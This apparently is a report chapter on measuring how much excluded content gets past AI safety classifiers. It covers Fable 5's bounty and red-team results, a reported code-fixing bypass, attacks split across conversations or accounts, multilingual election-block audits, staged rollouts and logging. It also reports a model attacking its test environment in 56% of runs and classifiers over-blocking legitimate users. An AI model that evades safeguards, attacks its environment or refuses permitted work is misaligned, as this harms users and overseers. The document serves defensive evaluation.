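| Public bounty, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two attacks, each on one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, then about five trying a published method | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks, but no universal attack |
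| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No successes |
| ALICE | Not published | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner, on Fable 5 | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known attacks | No successes |
| UK AI Security Institute, on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions and parts of longer tasks, but no reliable completion of a long one |

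Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts total testing time, including tests by the US government and Anthropic's own staff, at thousands of hours. None of the testers had found a universal attack.

The public bounty's two successes in 100,000 attempts should not be treated as a leakage rate of 0.002%, because another 100,000 hopeless attempts would have halved that figure without any change in the gate. Most attempts were probably quick tries, since 1,000 hours spread over 100,000 attempts is 36 seconds each. Once someone has an attack that works, nearly all of their requests may get through until the developer notices.

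The hours spent on testing are also hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute warned that the time and effort it spent didn't measure how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It was still changing its attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought the changes might make the attack work on complete tasks. The private bounty attracted few attempts, partly because of its identity checks. It was also so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

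Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The results fit that modest expectation but don't support a much stronger one. Testers worked mainly on tasks that Anthropic had chosen, so the results are weaker evidence about other tasks. Researchers at Amazon had found a different kind of bypass within days of the launch.

OpenAI designed its bounty for ChatGPT agent to measure how broadly an attack works. Selected researchers had to complete a "ladder" of several steps using a single strategy, so an attack that worked on only one question would not count.

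The severity of a leak also matters, and no rate measures it. A draft scale by Anthropic scores each attack on how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times worse than the one below. Thousands of leaks could score zero if they reveal only textbook material, while an attack could receive the top score after a single use.

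Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal attack. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. On that view, the speed of detection matters as much as the number of leaks. If each leaked request has only a 1% chance of being detected, someone who sends 300 still has about a 95% chance of getting caught, provided the chances are independent and the developer keeps the records.

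### Leakage that a sample of single requests misses

A large, well-labelled sample can still miss leakage because of how the developer drew it. For example, if 1% of traffic is in Greek, a random sample of 3,000 requests contains about 30 in Greek. Even if all 30 are clean, the leakage rate in Greek could be as high as 10% by the rule of three. *OffTopicEval* found large differences between languages, so the developer needs a separate sample for each language it supports.

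The share of excluded inputs that get through can also vary by app or interface. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 98.5% of single harmful requests in the company's chat app and 96.9% through the API without a system prompt. Failures were about twice as common through the API, and a sample taken only from the app would not show this difference.

Harm that builds up over many requests is harder to measure. Suppose ten people each pursue a dangerous project by asking 100 questions, none of which looks harmful alone. If a sample of 3,000 requests included three of their questions, even a careful reviewer would label them harmless. The measured leakage would be zero, although the model had helped with ten dangerous projects.

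The developer has to sample whole conversations or accounts to find such projects. A model can recognise one within a single conversation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked Mythos 5 for the parts of a fake-account influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as an ordinary technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what the user had assembled through the earlier ones. Someone who opens a new conversation for each part would be harder to catch, and OpenAI's threat model also includes attackers who spread their work over several accounts.

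Excluded material can also arrive in files, web pages and tool results, so the reviewer needs to see everything the model read and did, not just the typed message. This makes labeling slower and the stored records more sensitive.

### An outside audit of election questions

In 2024 Microsoft and Google added blocks to make their chatbots refuse questions about elections. *Chatbots* (2024), by the European research group AI Forensics, tested how well the blocks worked. The group had earlier found factual errors in 30% of Microsoft Copilot's answers to simple election questions.

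*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Copilot's block on election questions, run with planted inputs by people outside Microsoft. The researchers wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the 2024 European Parliament election and half about that year's US presidential election. They translated the questions into nine other languages, had native speakers check the translations, and sent each version to Copilot twice, for a total of 2,000 queries. A stock reply indicated that the block had triggered.

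Copilot blocked about half of the questions overall. The rate for European election questions depended heavily on the language. Stanusch and colleagues repeated part of the test three months later.

| Language | Blocked at first | Blocked three months later |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 90% | 30% |
| Polish | 80% | 28% |
| Italian | 74% | Not retested |
| French | 72% | Not retested |
| German | 28% | Not retested |

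Romanian, Swedish, Greek and Dutch were also below 30% at first. The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern, because German is among the EU's most widely spoken languages. Someone who tested the block only in English would have concluded that it worked fairly well.

Changing a few words in a question also affected how often Copilot blocked it. In a further test across five languages, Copilot blocked 91% of questions that used terms from the US election and 72% of those that used European terms. In Dutch, the rates were 74% and 39%.

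By the retest, the languages had become more equal, mainly because English had become much worse. The researchers retested by hand with 50 questions per language, so a measured rate of 30% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 18% to 45%, but the fall from 90% is far too large to be chance. They found the change by accident, and Microsoft had given little explanation of it.

Google's Gemini blocked 98% of questions in a smaller manual test of its website. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* also notes that Gemini refused every question about the electoral process in June 2024. But AI Forensics found no such block in the version of Gemini Google offered to programmers. ChatGPT's website had almost no block on election questions, and one of its answers wrongly stated that no member state had compulsory voting in European elections.

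Unlike a company testing its own system, the auditors didn't know exactly which questions Microsoft meant to block, so some apparent leaks may have been outside its excluded class. This uncertainty can't easily explain why the same question got through in German but not in English. The audit also measured only missed questions, so it doesn't show how often the blocks stopped unrelated ones.

Another group, AlgorithmWatch, tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot in August 2024, before regional elections in Germany. Marsh, a member of the organisation, describes the tests in *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*. He considered the chatbots still unsuitable as sources of political information. AlgorithmWatch reports that its work substantially improved Copilot's election safeguards in German. Limited access to data greatly restricted what it could learn about the other chatbots.

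### Logs and the privacy objection

A provider needs a record of the traffic to sample the unflagged inputs, reweight them or run a second detector over them later. Many business customers pay for AI services on the condition that the provider keeps no such record.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, organisations with "zero data retention" agreements could no longer use those agreements with the new models. From 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud platforms. The rule changed little for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

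Anthropic said it needed the records to investigate new attacks, especially those spread over many requests, and to find requests blocked by mistake. It promised not to train models on the records, to log every time an employee looked at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. By default, automated systems check the records for harmful content.

Customers objected to the data retention requirement. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because letting Anthropic store their data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. A hospital has a duty to its patients whatever Anthropic promises, and stored confidential prompts can be stolen.

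Within three months, Anthropic relented and let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention until a replacement was ready. In November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep the prompts and answers on their own servers.

This answers much of the privacy objection, but it makes measurement harder. An auditor who wants a random sample of all traffic may have to ask each customer for its part. If customers with 30% of the traffic decline, then even if a sample of the other 70% contains no excluded inputs, it gives no upper bound on how many got through in the withheld 30%. Criminals could also seek out the customers that keep the poorest records.

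Even the original rule was short for projects that last weeks or months, like those in OpenAI's threat model. A 30-day log would hold only part of a three-month project, and if an attack were discovered on day 40, the log would no longer contain its first requests. Keeping records longer only for suspicious accounts would help, but leaks are by definition requests that the gate didn't flag as suspicious.

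### Access and independence

An auditor needs access to the model to attack a gate, and also needs access to the traffic to estimate leakage in real use. That estimate would require random samples of both stopped and passed requests, the gate's scores for reweighting the samples, a written definition of the excluded class, and the dates of every change to the gate. AI Forensics had none of this for Copilot, so it had to build its own system to send questions through the website and collect the answers.

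Regulators can demand more information from companies. In May 2024, the European Commission asked Microsoft for internal documents and data about the risks of Bing's AI features, including Copilot. Companies' replies to such requests are not public, so researchers can't check them.

An auditor also needs labels that don't come from the gate or its makers. Grossman and Cormack point out that a set of labels compared with itself always has 100% recall, while an equally good set made by someone else might agree with only 70% of it. If a developer uses the same language model to produce the classifier's training examples and label the audit sample, the audit will tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's biology classifier against synthetic labels, so its 96% recall partly measures its agreement with whatever produced them. The second-stage monitor avoids this problem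 because experts made its labels by hand.

Reviewers should also label requests without knowing whether the gate passed them, because a reviewer who knows that every request in the sample got through will expect to find no excluded ones. Mixing in blocked and planted requests keeps reviewers from assuming that the gate passed everything they see.

Anthropic chose most of Fable 5's outside testers and published their results itself. It published the UK AI Security Institute's findings in the institute's own words, including the warning about comparing effort, which makes them easier to trust than a company's summary. But those findings concern attacks, and an equally independent estimate of how many excluded inputs get through in ordinary traffic would require Anthropic or its customers to let an outsider read a sample of users' inputs.

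## Releasing in stages and moving the boundary

Developers release models without knowing precisely how much excluded input the gate lets through, because nobody can read enough traffic to prove that the amount is close to zero. Releasing in stages limits the damage if the gate performs worse than it did in tests. A cautious developer first runs the gate without letting it block anything, then switches it on for a small share of users, and then releases the model to everyone. After that, the developer moves the boundary of the excluded class as evidence comes in.

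### Running the gate silently

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the gate scores live requests and records which ones it would have stopped, but doesn't stop any. The developer learns how often the gate would block people, which subjects it would block most, and whether it is fast enough under real load.

A silent gate doesn't block anything, so another safeguard is needed during the trial. If the new gate is replacing an old one, the old one can keep blocking. If a dangerous new model has no earlier gate, the developer can run the gate on an older model's traffic. That traffic is an imperfect match, because a gate that checks answers would be checking the older model's answers, and people may ask a stronger model harder questions. A silent run also can't show how people will react to being blocked.

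The same technique can show what a model does when nothing stops it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards in "observation-only mode". The tasks were extremely hard or impossible hacking problems, and the test measured whether the model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

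### What a 1% release reveals

In the next stage, the developer switches the gate on for a small share of users. Suppose the million requests in the opening example arrive in one day, and the developer releases the model to 1% of users, who send 10,000 of them. About ten of those 10,000 requests belong to the excluded class. The gate stops about 210 requests a day, 200 of them false blocks, and lets one excluded request through every ten days.

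If a mistake in the new version doubled the false-block rate to 4%, false blocks would rise from about 200 a day to about 400. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 14, so the developer would notice within a day.

Suppose instead that recall fell from 99% to 90%. Leaks would rise tenfold, to one a day, but the gate would still stop about 209 requests a day, down from 210. The developer would need roughly 1,000 days of counts to detect that change, even if nothing else about the traffic varied. In a small release, the developer can therefore detect a surge of false blocks within a day but learn almost nothing about leakage.

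Trialling a new model with 1% of users limits the harm from leaks, because the other 99% can't reach it. That protection is weaker against organised attackers. If the developer assigns accounts at random, someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one into the trial.

A developer can also choose the first users. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers before extending access through its Daybreak programme. Chosen users are less likely to be malicious, but they aren't representative of the public. Security testers send far more requests near the boundary than most people do, so their false-block rate is a poor predictor of the public's.

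### Conditions for moving on and going back

Evidence about leakage has to come mainly from planted inputs, expert-labelled test sets and attacks on the gate. The developer can write down in advance what results each stage requires, for example:

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Recall on test inputs meets the target, and no large group of users would lose much ordinary work | The gate is too slow, or it would block far more than planned |
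| Small share of users | False blocks match the silent run, planted inputs show no fall in recall, and skilled attackers have had time to try | False blocks surge, or an attack gets serious help from the model |
| Wider release, in steps such as 10% and 50% | Each step produces no new kind of failure | One attack works on many tasks, or the traffic changes sharply |
| Narrower excluded class | Reviewers find almost nothing dangerous among the requests that the gate would newly pass | Leaks appear in the newly permitted area, or a stronger model makes that area more dangerous |

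Writing the conditions down early matters because most of the pressure after launch is to relax the gate. Blocked users complain, while the people a leak might harm usually don't know it happened. Restoring an earlier gate also requires a working copy of it, and can't retrieve answers the model has already given.

### Measuring the effect of a narrower boundary

A developer who narrows the excluded class can measure the added leakage with fairly little work, because any new leak must be a request that the old gate stopped and the new one passes. The developer can run the new gate silently beside the old one and review the requests on which their decisions differ.

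Suppose the old gate stopped 20,970 requests per million and the new gate cuts that by 85%, to about 3,150, all of which the old gate also stopped. About 17,820 more requests per million would then reach the model. Reviewers label a random sample of 3,000 of these newly admitted requests and find none in the excluded class. By the rule of three, the change adds at most about 18 leaks per million requests. If reviewers had instead sampled 3,000 requests from the whole unflagged stream and found none in the excluded class, the upper bound would have been 979 leaks per million.

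The result reflects how people behaved under the old gate. Some users will have stopped asking about subjects it always blocked, and attackers will try the newly opened area once they learn of it. The developer should therefore take another sample after the change.

### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic staged the release of Fable 5 mainly by subject. In June, it offered Fable 5 to all its users at once but blocked almost all biology questions. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

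In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to reduce false positives as quickly as possible. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back over time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with broad exclusions |
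| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls after learning of a bypass, and Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a retrained cybersecurity classifier |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces a rewritten biology classifier that causes far fewer fallbacks |
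| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and lets it search for software vulnerabilities |
| November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 |

The order reached Anthropic three days after the launch and took effect immediately. It covered every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the model. Its other models stayed available.

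In its statement that day, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a bypass. The reported technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic complied but argued that one narrow bypass should not force the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It thought the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

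In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, which supports its view that this bypass added little danger. But the two sides had not agreed beforehand which failures would justify a suspension. Anthropic later acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and proposed its severity scale partly for that reason. It also promised to monitor reports of bypasses around the clock, begin countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases, and let the government test new models and their safeguards before broad release. None of these promises specifies when a model should go offline.

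Anthropic fixed the problem by widening the excluded region around the reported technique, which caused more false blocks for programmers. It did not publish how many more. Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards.

In August Anthropic narrowed the excluded region by rewriting its biology classifier. It estimated that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic didn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

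Two published descriptions of the 85% figure differ. In September, Anthropic said the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim than an 85% fall in all biology fallbacks. If such requests had made up 90% of the earlier fallbacks and nothing else changed, the total would have fallen by only about 77%.

### Evidence on leakage after the changes

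Anthropic's August announcement gave the drop in fallbacks but no measure of leakage before or after the rewrite. The company said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. On 30 June, it had published a success rate of over 99% for blocking one technique, but no figure for the extra false blocks.

Fallbacks can fall sharply whether leakage is low or high. In the running example, a gate that stops 3,150 requests might catch 990 excluded ones and make 2,160 false blocks, for a recall of 99%. It might instead catch 500 and make 2,650 false blocks, for a recall of 50%. Raising the threshold would also reduce fallbacks without improving the classifier.

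Anthropic could have compared the two classifiers on the requests that the old one stopped, and may have done so without publishing the result. It has some reason not to publish recall figures for each topic, because attackers could use them to find the topics the classifier detects least well. A single figure for all excluded biology, with the size of the test set, would reveal much less.

The September release came with somewhat more evidence, at least on cybersecurity. Anthropic had commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, along with automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reported no evidence of a bypass at the "critical" level, the highest on its scale. This does not rule out less severe bypasses, and the announcement gives no leakage rate.

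Anthropic also expected about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the reduction as 60% fewer false positives, but it may have meant to block some of those requests under its July policy. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs still go to Opus models.

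The September change also allowed more cybersecurity work on a more capable model. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model Anthropic had released. Fable 5.2 followed in November, with strong safeguards still in place for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes it as the company's most capable model for technical work.

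### How robotaxis add roads and lose them again

Robotaxi operators start with a small permitted region and add to it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, begins with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By November 2026, Waymo operated in 15 US cities.

Waymo offered public rides on city streets before it offered them on motorways. Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* dates the first public motorway rides to November 2025, in three areas. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists five areas that had motorway rides a year later: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

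Waymo's cars were supposed to stay out of construction zones on those motorways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives Waymo's account of what went wrong. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing motorway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

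Waymo restricted motorway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June to help the cars recognise construction zones and slow down when they might be in one. Motorway service began to resume on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that even after the repair, Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from the state's motorways, effective 11 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a state spokesperson noting that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

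Waymo then stopped motorway rides in every market and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It continued to test on motorways with trained specialists behind the wheel. California has set no timetable for letting the rides resume. It first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

A map can keep a car off motorways altogether, but it may not show a lane that workers closed an hour ago. Waymo had permitted a large region that contained small, moving exclusions, such as closed lanes, which the cars had to detect themselves. The same structure arises in biology when a developer allows medical questions but still excludes some virology.

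The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. The cars share their software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next may too. A thousand incident-free trips past the same ten closures are therefore closer to ten independent tests than to a thousand. Language models can fail in the same way, because an attack that works for one person can work for everyone who copies it.

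On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo narrowed the cars' "approved scope of operation" the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding. When it filed the report in May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA required an amended report describing it.

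Waymo narrowed the permitted conditions quickly because it didn't first have to work out why the car kept going, but this also meant cancelling some journeys that would have been safe. A language-model developer could prepare to do the same by keeping a broader classifier ready to switch on while engineers investigate a bypass. A broader classifier alone wouldn't have satisfied the June export order, which applied to users rather than topics.

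### Agreeing on changes in advance

The maker of an AI medical device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing the device significantly. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without another submission.

The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

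- A description of each planned change, specific enough for someone to check.
- A protocol for making it, including the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results required to pass, and how the update will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together.

The eye-screening system's US approval covers one model of camera. A plan might let the maker add a second camera only if the system detects at least 90% of diseased eyes and clears at least 85% of healthy ones in 1,000 new patients. Screening for a different disease would change the system's intended use, so it would need a new submission.

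A similar plan for Fable 5 could have stated in June which biology questions Anthropic hoped to permit, what recall the new classifier would need on virology and toxicology, and who would check it. Outsiders could then have compared the August results with a standard set in advance. At launch, Anthropic had announced the direction of change but no test that the new classifier had to pass. In July, Anthropic warned that its cybersecurity classifiers might change in response to feedback and experience.

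Copying the FDA's approach exactly would be a mistake because attackers adapt to a gate, whereas eye disease doesn't adapt to a screening system. A developer who discovers a serious bypass can't wait for a study of 1,000 cases before blocking it. The plan could let the developer widen the excluded class immediately but require passing a test before narrowing it. The developer could publish the recall needed to pass while keeping the test questions secret.

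### What each change reopens

A new model can change the harm from leakage even if the gate stays the same. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If ten such requests got past a gate, Sol would answer about four and Astra about one. But Astra is much better at hacking, so its one answer could do more damage than Sol's four. The gate may change too, since a probe has to be retrained for the new model's activations, and a classifier that checks answers will have to process text written in a different style.

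When a developer replaces a classifier, it has to measure both error rates again. The new classifier's scores may not mean the same thing as the old one's, so the developer also has to choose a new threshold. It should also retry every known attack, as OpenAI did before releasing Astra. Blocking them all is only weak evidence that the classifier will block new attacks, because engineers will usually have trained it on the known ones. OpenAI therefore also began a new round of attacks.

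Changing the fallback model doesn't affect the gate's recall or false-block rate, but it does change the effect of a block. When Anthropic moved Fable 5's biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, wrongly blocked biologists got better answers, but so did people the gate was right to block. The developer has to test the new fallback model on the dangerous tasks and recalculate the threshold, because false blocks and misses now have different consequences.

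Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, biology classifier and biology fallback between launch and 7 August, and replaced the model itself on 1 September. A measurement from June may therefore describe a system that no longer exists. Developers can rerun a few hundred planted inputs after every change, but a serious campaign by expert attackers takes days or weeks. If the model and the classifier change together, running the old classifier silently beside the new one helps show which caused a shift in the results.
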